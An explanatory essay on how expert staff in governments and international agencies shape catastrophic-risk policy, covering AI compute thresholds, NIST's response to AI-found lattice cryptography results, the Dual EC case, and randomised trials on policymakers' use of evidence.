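# Expert staff in governments and international agencies, and their influence on catastrophic risk policy

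## Which public bodies decide on catastrophic risks, and who works in them

Catastrophic risks are risks of millions of deaths or lasting disruption to society, for example from a pandemic, a nuclear war or advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Companies build most of the AI systems that worry people, and university and commercial laboratories do much of the relevant biology, but states and the organisations they run jointly hold the power to forbid, inspect or retaliate. Many of these bodies employ few people who understand the technologies. Much recent career advice concludes that a competent specialist can make a large difference by working for one of them. Whether that is right depends on who decides what and how close specialists can get to those decisions.

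### What the law counts as a catastrophe

In December 2022, the US Congress wrote a definition of global catastrophic risk into law in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The act, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines it as a risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines existential risk more narrowly, as the possibility of human extinction. The act's examples of global catastrophic risks include natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and supervolcano eruptions, as well as nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, and the misuse or accidental failure of emerging technologies. The last category covers AI, though the act does not name it.

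The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, sets a threshold far below a million deaths. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Officials who use the phrase "catastrophic risk" may therefore have very different events in mind.

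### Powers that only states hold

Most of the other powers depend on legislation. In the United States, only Congress can pass binding national laws, and some steps require a law, such as creating or abolishing a federal agency or raising taxes. A president's executive order cannot override a law. The president proposes a budget each year, currently roughly $6 trillion, but Congress sets the final amounts.

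Export control is the important power over AI hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, administers the controls on advanced AI chips. It can restrict or block sales by US companies to foreign buyers when a sale could threaten national security.

Intelligence agencies also gather secret information on foreign weapons programmes and technology, which only people with a security clearance (official permission granted after a background investigation) can see. Outside experts who dispute a classified assessment therefore have to do so without seeing the evidence behind it.

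In an emergency, how fast a public body can act matters more than how broad its authority is. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy imposed a naval quarantine and negotiated with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev over 13 days, and Congress did not convene to debate the response. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to work on global problems, uses this example in its November 2025 guide *The US AI policy landscape*. It expects that in a fast-moving AI crisis, the White House would be one of the few places in government able to respond within hours.

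Treaties require agreement between states, and the examples in 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) suggest a mixed record. The Montreal Protocol, in effect since 1989, led to dramatic cuts in many of the gases that destroy the ozone layer. By 2019, some three decades of climate negotiations had not stopped global carbon emissions from rising. An agreement on advanced AI might be easier to reach than one on carbon if only a few actors can build the systems, but harder if each of them gains a lot by being ahead.

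Besides formal powers, which laws grant and courts can enforce, public bodies have informal ones, such as convening people, setting an agenda and making the better argument. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy brought agencies together on methods for evaluating AI and helped shape how they used their resources, although it did not control the funding. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reports that in October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (his preferred term for AI) to coordinate the federal government's AI work. He put the Director of National Intelligence in charge, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

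Responsibility for catastrophic risk is divided among many public bodies. In a 2022 act, the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk and required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate it with sixteen other groups of officials. These included the president's national security adviser, the Secretary of Energy, and the directors of the FBI and the US Geological Survey.

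### From the elected leader to the adviser

Political appointees rank just below a government's elected leader. They set strategy for a department or office, and usually leave when the leadership that chose them does. In the United States, the most senior appointees also need the Senate's consent.

The civil servants below them are career employees who stay when the governing party changes. They carry out policy, which includes interpreting it, and much of a policy's effect depends on their interpretation. In the US federal government, the top layer of the civil service, the Senior Executive Service, links the appointees to the rest of the staff.

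Contractors work for the government without being part of it. The research organisation RAND is the best-known American example, and federally funded research centres also do technical and policy studies for agencies. Advisers have no authority and can influence decisions only if officials listen to them. Some sit on official panels such as the president's council of advisers on science and technology, from which Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks. Others work at think tanks and advise someone in office informally. People move between all these positions over a career, and a new administration often fills its political posts from think tanks that share its views.

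Information mostly travels from the bottom up, which gives specialists some influence. Elected officials are necessarily generalists, and according to 80,000 Hours they rely on specialists inside government both to carry out their decisions and to form their priorities and goals. This influence is strictly limited near the top, where White House staff must advance the administration's policies whatever they personally think of them.

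Leaders can also change whom expert staff report to, and so who hears their findings first. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), belongs to the Department of Commerce. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre, and the administration planned to have three of its senior staff report to them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes some critics' fears that officials could now alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the AI industry. Others expect that closeness to the president will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

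### Executive and legislature

The executive runs the agencies and carries out the laws. The legislature writes the laws, approves funding and monitors how the executive uses both. An American agency therefore answers to both Congress, which sets its mission and budget, and the White House, which directs its daily work. Congress oversees agencies through public hearings, reporting requirements and subpoenas. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the two branches are less separate because ministers sit in the legislature and normally command a majority there.

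In Congress, personal staff work for one member and handle everything from constituents' problems to a wide range of policy issues. Committee staff work on their committee's subject and are more involved in writing legislation. Because committees amend bills and decide which ones go forward, a specialist usually has more direct influence working for a committee than for a single member.

Few bills pass on their own, so most policy changes have to be attached to a bill that Congress must pass anyway. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, for example, became law as part of the annual defence authorisation. This makes legislation slow and easy to block, but also durable. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the AI testing centre into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced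 by House Science* (2026) reports. An office without such a law depends far more on the goodwill of the current administration. However, *The US AI policy landscape* cautions anyone who would choose Congress for this durability that influence over policy has shifted steadily towards the executive in recent decades.

### National agencies and international secretariats

A national agency can give orders to a company. An international secretariat, the permanent staff of an international organisation or treaty, serves the member states, which take the decisions, and has no power to give them orders.

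In May 2025, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement, and they wrote into it that nothing in the text gives the WHO Secretariat "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws or policies. The passage, quoted in the Pan American Health Organization's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025), also rules out any power to impose travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns. Before the agreement could take effect, states still had to negotiate an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, and then sixty states had to ratify the agreement.

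States also control the budget. *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (WHO, 2025) reports that delegates at the same meeting approved $4.2 billion for 2026–2027, down from the $5.3 billion initially proposed. Specialists in such a secretariat can draft, measure, warn and bring people together, but they depend on governments to act.

The European Union's member states have given the European Commission enforcement powers, so its officials can act against a company directly.

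### The main bodies

- The Executive Office of the President, or White House, sets priorities for the US agencies and drafts the budget proposal.
- The US Department of Commerce runs export controls and houses CAISSI, which tests AI models.
- The Department of Energy oversees the national laboratories, with their supercomputers, and works on nuclear security.
- The Department of Defense decides how the US military uses AI and helps other countries to prevent the spread of biological weapons.
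- The State Department conducts diplomacy, including arms control.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention works on public health in the US and on disease control worldwide.
- Congress makes federal law and sets the federal budget.
- American state governments, California's above all, regulate AI companies where federal law leaves them room.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests AI models for the British government.
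- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.
- The WHO coordinates the international response to disease outbreaks.
- The Biological Weapons Convention is the treaty that bans biological weapons, and a secretariat supports its members' meetings.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons.

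### The argument for government work

80,000 Hours has made the fullest case for working in government. *Working in US AI policy*, which it revised in 2023, gives four reasons: the US government is powerful and likely to be involved in advanced AI, individuals inside it can have a large effect, it is short of AI skills, and government was already a good default career. 80,000 Hours' *Policy and political skills* extends the reasoning to other problems and to any powerful institution, including the United Nations. Its *AI policy in the US government* emphasizes implementation, arguing that getting the details right is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with ideas. Outside 80,000 Hours, *Why more EAs should work in government* addresses followers of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and presents government as a tool the movement underuses.

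People wanted scientists in government long before they worried about AI. President Eisenhower appointed a full-time science adviser in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Lecturing at Harvard in 1960, the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow called for scientists at every level of government. He also warned against letting one scientist's judgement go unchecked, using Winston Churchill's adviser Frederick Lindemann as his example.

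Taken apart, the modern argument needs something like six premises:

1. Public bodies will take decisions that make a catastrophe noticeably more or less likely.
2. The people who formally take those decisions rely on what their staff tell them.
3. Few of the staff understand the technology in question.
4. A specialist can get hired, and can be in the right office when the decision comes.
5. The specialist will do something that the likely alternative occupant of the post would not have done.
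6. The difference will be for the better.

80,000 Hours has changed its view of the government's power over AI. *Working in US AI policy* recommended a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington, partly because the companies were likely to matter more to AI's development in the near term, though it said this could change if the government took a more active role. By November 2025, 80,000 Hours was writing that the US government may be the most important actor in how AI develops.

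The premises also affect one another. Low pay and slow, opaque hiring help make expertise scarce in government, and they also make it harder for the next specialist to get in. Expertise becomes less scarce as people take the advice. 80,000 Hours expects each additional specialist to have less impact as their numbers grow, although it thought the field was still far from the point where this would matter.

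The people who make the argument offer the least support for its last two premises. 80,000 Hours says it does not know how far concern about AI's long-term effects leads someone to make better decisions than a typical talented official. It also warns that a well-meaning newcomer can do damage, for instance by tying AI safety to one political camp or by giving the false impression that somebody has the risks under control.

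It also predicts that the median person who goes into AI policy will have little social impact, so the case for working in the field rests on the chance of a very large impact. For that to happen, the right person must be in the right place and have the foresight to act well. AI policy must also have critical junctures, moments that set a course which is hard to change afterwards, and coordinating countries and companies must be hard enough to need help but not hopeless.

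## How specialist staff change a government decision

Specialists in government rarely make the big decisions, but they influence them by changing what reaches the people who do. They get several chances to do this because a policy passes through many stages between the first warning and the last inspection. A US plan to make companies report their largest AI training runs went through most of these stages between 2023 and 2025 before it was abandoned, so it also shows how specialists' work can be lost.

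### From a warning to an inspection

The plan grew out of a worry that a company might build a model able to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons without the government knowing. At this early stage, a specialist receives research papers, test results, intelligence reports and company announcements, and tries to summarize in a page or two how serious the danger is and how soon it might arrive. The head of the unit can decline to pass the summary on. More often, it has no effect because it goes to an office with no power over the subject, or because its author has hedged so much that readers cannot tell what to do about it.

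A specialist's concern gets onto the agenda only if officials with very little time make time for it. The specialist may get a day's notice to brief a senior official, and supplies talking points, a paragraph for a speech, or an explanation of what would happen if the government did nothing. Political appointees choose what goes forward, and a budget fight or a war can push everything else aside for months. AI received this attention in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order that, among many other things, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training very large models.

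Before that, officials had to draft the options. They start from a goal set by their superiors, roughly "we need to know who is building these things", and return a short list with the cost and legal basis of each option. Mandatory reporting could be based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry. A licensing system would probably have needed a new law from Congress. Senior officials pick from the list, and sometimes choose an option that the specialist included only for comparison. Options left off the list are seldom added later.

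Other departments then read the draft and send back edits. In the US, part of the White House budget office runs this process for important regulations. The specialist answers objections and offers compromise wording. A defence department may want its contractors exempted, for example, and a trade department may worry about exports. Disputes that the drafters cannot settle go to their superiors, who may know little about the technology. Edits that each look harmless can together remove most of what the draft required.

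Lawyers turn the agreed policy into legal text. A specialist who sees the text in time can check whether it covers the right companies and machines, but the lawyers decide its form and the department's leaders decide its substance. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule that would require companies to report every quarter on their largest training runs, and asked for public comments. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The leaders who wanted the rule had left, and the department never issued a final version, although nobody had refuted the analysis behind it.

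The last two stages are easier to see in cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret and authentic. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, sets security standards for federal computer systems outside national security. Its specialists carry out policy by writing instructions for using finished standards. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) lists which existing methods a future quantum computer could break and what should replace them. All five authors worked in NIST's computer security division, and one had left by the time the report came out in October 2026. Agencies still have to find the money and people to make the switch, and without them good guidance can go unused.

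NIST and a Canadian partner agency check whether commercial products follow the standards. Reviewers receive hundreds of pages of laboratory results, some in files that a computer cannot search, and decide whether buyers can trust the product's cryptography. The 30 most recent reviews took 348 days on average, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). NIST had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, but the programme's manager, David Hawes, said it had done so "in spite of the loss" of staff.

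### Kingdon's policy window

Policymaking is less orderly than this sequence suggests. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that solutions often exist before anyone in power notices the problem they are meant to solve. He based this on 247 interviews over four years with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington.

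Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people decide that something needs fixing because of a statistic, a crisis or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists circulate, criticise and combine proposals, and the proposals that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable and acceptable to the people whose votes they need. The political stream consists of elections, changes of administration, pressure from interest groups and the public mood. A policy window opens when a change in problems or politics gives advocates a chance to join all three streams. It may close within weeks because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, because they failed and lost interest, or because the people who cared have moved on.

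He also found that presidents, appointees and prominent members of Congress do most to decide which subjects get attention, while career officials, congressional staff and academics have more influence over the alternatives. A specialist's realistic aim is therefore to have a workable proposal ready when someone else opens a policy window, since few people can devise, cost and clear a new proposal in the time available.

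The reporting plan in Biden's order fits this pattern. It set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training computation, the total arithmetic that computers perform to produce a model. Three months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) had suggested in *Frontier AI Regulation* defining the most worrying models by training computation, and given 10²⁶ as an example. It is hard to say whether the drafters took the number from that paper, but the idea was already in circulation when they needed a threshold.

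A ready proposal may still be the wrong one. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the American opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws on it in 2016 and 2018, but they dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which continued through 2022. Kingdon's model is much better at explaining a decision afterwards than at predicting when the next window will open, so it is less useful to someone choosing a job.

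### Whom busy officials believe

A minister or member of Congress who hears two experts disagree about AI usually cannot check the technical argument. They can more easily judge the experts by who has been right before, who brings bad news early, and who seems to be selling something. This is a sensible use of limited time, and it means a fairly junior adviser whom the official knows well can matter more than a famous professor they have met once. 80,000 Hours ranks relationships alongside subject knowledge among the skills that government work requires, because officials often make decisions in informal conversations. But when an adviser leaves, their successor does not automatically inherit the official's trust.

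Political scientists have found some evidence that individual staff members influence the legislators they work for. *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the US House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017) tracked important aides who moved from one member's office to another. Members who had employed the same aide were more alike in their voting and legislative effectiveness than would otherwise be expected. This may be partly because aides tend to look for a new employer who resembles the last.

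Staff can also mislead the people who depend on them. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, asked senior congressional aides how much their constituents supported five policies, including background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide. The aides' answers differed systematically from estimates based on large opinion surveys. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were less accurate, and aides in general tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. In an experiment within the survey, aides treated letters from businesses as more representative of local opinion than letters from ordinary constituents.

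Only about a hundred aides answered, roughly a tenth of those the researchers approached, and they were estimating public opinion, not technical facts. Still, the finding about sources of information is a concern for AI policy, because AI companies know the most about their own models and can afford to send people to explain them. An aide with technical training can at least ask what a company has left out. But that aide will have blind spots too, and people are less likely to challenge the mistakes of an adviser they trust.

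### Drafting a threshold for training computation

Knowledge of the technology matters most visibly in the drafting. Suppose a legislature wants safety tests for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For common language models, training takes about six operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text:

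training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A drafter who finds "operations" obscure might write "models with more than 500 billion parameters" instead, because companies have often advertised their models by size. Three hypothetical models illustrate the effect of this change.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Above 500 billion parameters? | Above 10²⁶ operations? |
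|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 billion | 1 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| B | 200 billion | 100 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes |
| C | 1 trillion, of which 50 billion work on each token | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |

The simpler wording covers models A and C but misses B, which took 33 times as much computation as A and is probably the most capable of the three. Model C is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters to process each token. An official who put all one trillion parameters into the formula would get 1.2 × 10²⁶, 20 times the correct figure, and would order tests for a model well below the limit.

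Small mistakes in wording can be worse. A threshold of "10²⁶ operations per second", instead of 10²⁶ operations in total, would cover nobody, because an advanced AI chip performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second and a company would need a hundred billion of them to reach it. A rule that counts only "floating-point operations", meaning arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, would leave out any training done in whole numbers. Biden's order and California's 2025 act on frontier models include both by saying "integer or floating-point operations".

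Now suppose the rule counts only computation "in a single training run". The developer of B can stop halfway, save the model and begin a second run from the saved copy. Each run takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so neither reaches the limit. To prevent this, California's act counts later fine-tuning and other material changes as part of the original run. But if a rule simply adds everything up, a small firm that downloads B and trains it on another 100 million tokens would become legally responsible for a frontier model, even though it used only 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of the original amount. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation, which for B is 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

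A developer could also train a huge model, keep it private, and use its answers to train a much smaller one that it sells. If the rule applies only to models on sale and does not count the computation used to produce their training data, it will not cover the smaller model.

However the law is worded, a fixed computation threshold soon goes out of date. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company could match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with an eighth of the computation, 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, and stay far below the limit. Specialised models can be worrying with much less computation, which is why Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for those trained mainly on biological sequences. A specialist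 would probably advise letting an agency revise the threshold. Legislators may refuse on the reasonable ground that this gives officials power over who must obey the law.

### NIST and the lattice results

In late 2026 NIST's cryptographers had to judge a result that sounded alarming. Two of the agency's main standards for resisting attacks by future quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems that seem very hard to solve. These problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic, an AI company, had used unreleased versions of its Claude model to look for weaknesses. It sent drafts of the results to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November (Otto 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*) and published four papers on 30 November.

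In the two weeks in between, false claims spread on social media that someone had broken RSA, an older encryption method that protects much of the internet (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). During that time, 21 cryptographers from universities and industry formed a panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, to assess such discoveries.

One of the papers gave a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the work grows far more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. This did not break the standards, though a non-specialist could easily think it did. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the standards build their lattices from several blocks of size n, and the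 new method gains its advantage as n grows. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks. At the sizes people use, the attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far too slow to be practical. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions.

The panel expected others to improve the attack but could not say whether the improvements would matter in practice. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, using their highest security levels where possible, and combining methods based on different mathematics. It also urged NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they were less efficient. The other three papers were somewhat reassuring because they strengthened the case for lattices without the special structure the attack exploits.

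Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a mathematical assumption does not necessarily break a system built on it. This distinction mattered to the government because if officials had suspended the standards, agencies would have stayed longer on RSA and similar methods, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. Agencies also had deadlines to meet, since an executive order of June 2026 requires the most important systems to switch by 2030 for key exchange and by 2031 for digital signatures.

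On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It told organisations to speed up the transition, starting with critical systems, and said that it and cryptographers elsewhere urgently needed to revisit their projections given AI's progress.

A second set of discoveries made the message harder to communicate. On 2 December three US security bodies had warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*, noted that it was unclear at the time whether the warning referred to the lattice papers. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI clarified in a joint statement that the weaknesses were unrelated to those papers and did not affect NIST's new standards. An official who confused the two sets of discoveries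 might have abandoned the standards that protected against the newly found weaknesses.

NIST might well have got this right without its own cryptographers. The panel had published its verdict three days earlier, Anthropic itself denied any practical threat, and officials could have repeated what they were told. But they would have been relying on the company that found the attack, a newly formed panel, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes as well as protecting them.

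NIST had once relied on the NSA in this way, with bad results. In the 2000s the two agencies wrote standards for generating the random numbers that cryptography needs, and the NSA supplied a method called Dual EC. Whoever chose two of its parameters could have built in a secret way to predict its output. People pointed out this danger and a statistical flaw while the standard was still in preparation, but NIST kept the method. NIST didn't tell users to stop using it until 2013, after news stories based on Edward Snowden's leaks suggested that the NSA had put in a backdoor.

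Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, attributes the agency's mistake in standardizing Dual EC DRBG partly to its reliance on the NSA (*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, 2015). NIST had cryptographers at the time, who had supplied two of the other methods in the same standard, but it lacked expertise in elliptic curves, the branch of mathematics involved. Kelsey also blames an editing committee that ignored or played down outside criticism, the method's champion on that committee, and poor record-keeping, so more experts alone might not have prevented the mistake. Outside reviewers also blamed both missing expertise and too much trust in the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014).

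Correct outside advice was available in the Dual EC case, but it did not help because nobody with enough knowledge and standing inside NIST acted on it. In July 2014 the agency's advisory board called for more cryptographers and, according to NIST, wanted the agency to be "in a position to assess" the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted". The acting director agreed.

In the lattice case, NIST's specialists probably had most of their influence years before the announcement. The agency asked cryptographers worldwide for quantum-resistant methods in 2016, published its first standards in 2024, and later chose a backup, HQC, that does not depend on lattices. When the warnings came in 2026, the government already had something to switch to, much as Kingdon would have advised. NIST's ability to repeat this is less certain. CyberScoop reported that by early 2026 the agency's information technology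 laboratory, which includes the computer security division, had lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left.

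## What experiments show about informing policymakers

NIST's cryptographers probably changed their agency's decisions, but nobody can rerun those years without them to check. For firmer evidence, researchers have run randomised trials, in which chance decides which officials receive information. With enough officials in each group, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the information. Most of these trials test outsiders who bring evidence to officials, so they are weak evidence about specialists on staff. They mainly test one premise of the argument for working in government, that people in power act on what experts tell them.

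### Matching researchers with congressional offices

In 2019 a team led from Pennsylvania State University ran what it believes was the first such trial in the US Congress (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021, *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*). The team recruited 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers to work on child and family policy, and tested its own programme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. A trained go-between met an office's staff and asked what they were working on and what they needed to know. The go-between then arranged a meeting with suitable people from a network of researchers who had learned how Congress works and what the lobbying rules allow. Offices could ask for a fact sheet, a briefing, a witness for a hearing or comments on a draft bill, but the researchers could not lobby. Offices in the control group received only publicly available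 research materials.

About six months later, staff in the programme rated research 7% more useful for understanding issues than the control group did. The groups did not differ detectably in how much they valued research for designing policy or for defending a position they already held.

The team also read the 405 bills on children and families that the offices introduced in the first six months, and found language about research evidence in 108 of them. About 23% more programme offices than control offices introduced a bill with such language, and 21% fewer introduced one without it. The programme did not make offices more likely to introduce child and family bills overall, and the two groups had looked similar in the six months before the trial.

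The result for bills is more convincing than the one for attitudes, because polite survey answers could not have produced it. But the measure is crude, since a bill counted as using evidence if it cited studies, reported statistics or called for new research. After a friendly meeting with a professor, an aide might add a clause asking for a study and leave the rest of the bill unchanged. The trial did not assess whether the bills were better policy, and most bills introduced in Congress never become law.

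Crowley and Scott report in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (2023) that, over 30 years, federal bills on behavioural health that explicitly cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as bills that did not. This is only a correlation, and sponsors probably draft a bill more carefully when they expect it to pass. They may also cite research to justify positions they already hold. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues studied scientists on one-year placements in Congress and the staff around them, and found in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking* (2024) that offices mostly use science this way.

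The Pennsylvania group has since run a randomised trial of emailing research to state legislators, described in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023). *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024), a review of the group's trials, reports that state legislators who were emailed research referred to research in over 20% more of their social media posts than the control group. However, a post is even further from a decision than a bill is. The review also includes a newer trial, but that trial is about getting more researchers to take part and does not measure what legislators do.

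The programme at least takes little of researchers' time. In an earlier pilot, about 30 researchers spent 288 hours answering 79 requests from ten congressional offices, or under four hours per request.

### Brazilian mayors and the reminder letter

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, run with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, that together covered 2,150 municipalities. Brazilian mayors can change many local policies alone, unlike members of Congress, who need hundreds of colleagues to change a law.

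In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores in their own municipality. They held lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn what a real study had found. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, though the conversion into dollars rests on several assumptions. They offered more tickets for the results of larger studies.

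After seeing a result, participants moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it on average. An official who had expected a gain of 10 points and then read about a gain of 4 would revise the estimate to roughly 8. About a quarter of participants did not change their estimates at all. Participants also gave too little weight to sample size. The Colombian study in the experiment was 10.9 times as large as the Jamaican one, so in a strict calculation it would have received 10.9 times as much weight relative to their prior opinion, but they gave it 1.8 times as much.

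The second experiment tested whether mayors would act. In late 2016 the confederation held a convention for mayors about to begin a term. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of them, chosen at random from 1,818, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Several earlier trials had found that such letters work. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders. In the control group 32% did, and attending the session raised the figure by 10.3 percentage points.

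It is easy to misread that number. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and younger and college-educated mayors were more likely to come. If the researchers had simply compared mayors who attended with mayors who stayed away, they would have mixed up the effect of the session with the effect of being an energetic young mayor. They compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and scaled up the difference:

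effect of attending ≈ (adoption among invited − adoption among uninvited) ÷ share of invited who attended

Multiplying 10.3 points by 0.379 gives an effect of about 4 points for an invitation. The 10.3-point estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points.

Two other results make a real effect more plausible. Tax officials in the invited municipalities also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, even though the mayors were the ones who attended the session, so the mayors had presumably passed the information on. The session had no effect on the use of online procurement, which it did not cover, so attending mayors were probably not just claiming to do more of everything.

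Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked equally well, so the result may not show that evidence persuaded the mayors. The mayors heard about the letters at their own association's convention, in a session that carried the names of Columbia and Harvard. If they were responding to who gave the advice, bad advice from an equally respected source could have worked just as well.

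### Why cities ignore their own results

Even officials who have good evidence from their own city often fail to use it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with a "nudge unit", a team that uses behavioural science to improve government letters and emails. A typical trial tested whether a simpler letter would get more people to pay an overdue fine. City staff had helped design the trials and had cleared any political obstacles beforehand, and the changes cost very little. From March 2021, the researchers asked each department whether it was using the new version, and in 27% of cases it was.

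The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a new version. They adopted 30% of the versions that had produced a statistically significant improvement, and 25% of those that had done worse than the old version or no letter. They adopted versions with larger effects somewhat more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending some version of the letter before the trial. Cities that had been sending one kept the improved wording in 14 of 21 cases. When the letter was new, cities kept it in only 6 of 52 cases and generally stopped sending anything in the rest. Academics and nudge unit staff had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inertia. An existing letter already has a budget and staff to send it, so changing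 the text is easy, whereas someone has to arrange both for a new letter once the experimenters have left.

The cities were not randomly assigned to have old or new letters, so something else might explain part of the gap, but it remained when the researchers compared letters within the same city. City employees gave a similar account in a survey. They said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence near the bottom. Adoption was also more common where the original contact still worked for the city (33% versus 19%). This is weak evidence because there were only 20 adoptions in total, but it is consistent with the idea that a finding needs someone inside the city government to support it.

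If the cities had adopted every version that worked, the outcomes they were targeting would have improved by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Because of inertia, the actual improvement was about 0.9.

### How officials read uncertain numbers

Officials who do pay attention may still draw the wrong conclusion. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, mainly at workshops of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They asked people how likely a development programme was to have various effects, showed them new results, and asked again. Only 162 of the 526 eligible people at the workshops completed the survey, mostly because there was only time for it during breaks. People who attend a week-long workshop on evaluation probably also value evidence more than their colleagues at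 home.

Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical account of how to revise a belief. In its simplest form:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = variance of old estimate ÷ (variance of old estimate + variance of study)

The variance measures uncertainty, so a precise study should move people further than a rough one. Suppose an official's own estimate has a variance of 4. The official should move 80% of the way to the result of a precise study with a variance of 1 (k = 0.8), but only 20% of the way to that of a rough study with a variance of 16 (k = 0.2). Participants treated precise and rough studies too much alike, as if k were, say, 0.6 for the precise study and 0.4 for the rough one. They also moved further in response to good news than to bad.

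Compared with someone who started from the same beliefs and followed the rule, a person with both biases would expect a programme to work almost 10% better, and their range of plausible effects would be 31% too narrow. The researchers in the sample were not noticeably less biased than the officials, but they started out less confident, even though they knew more about the programmes.

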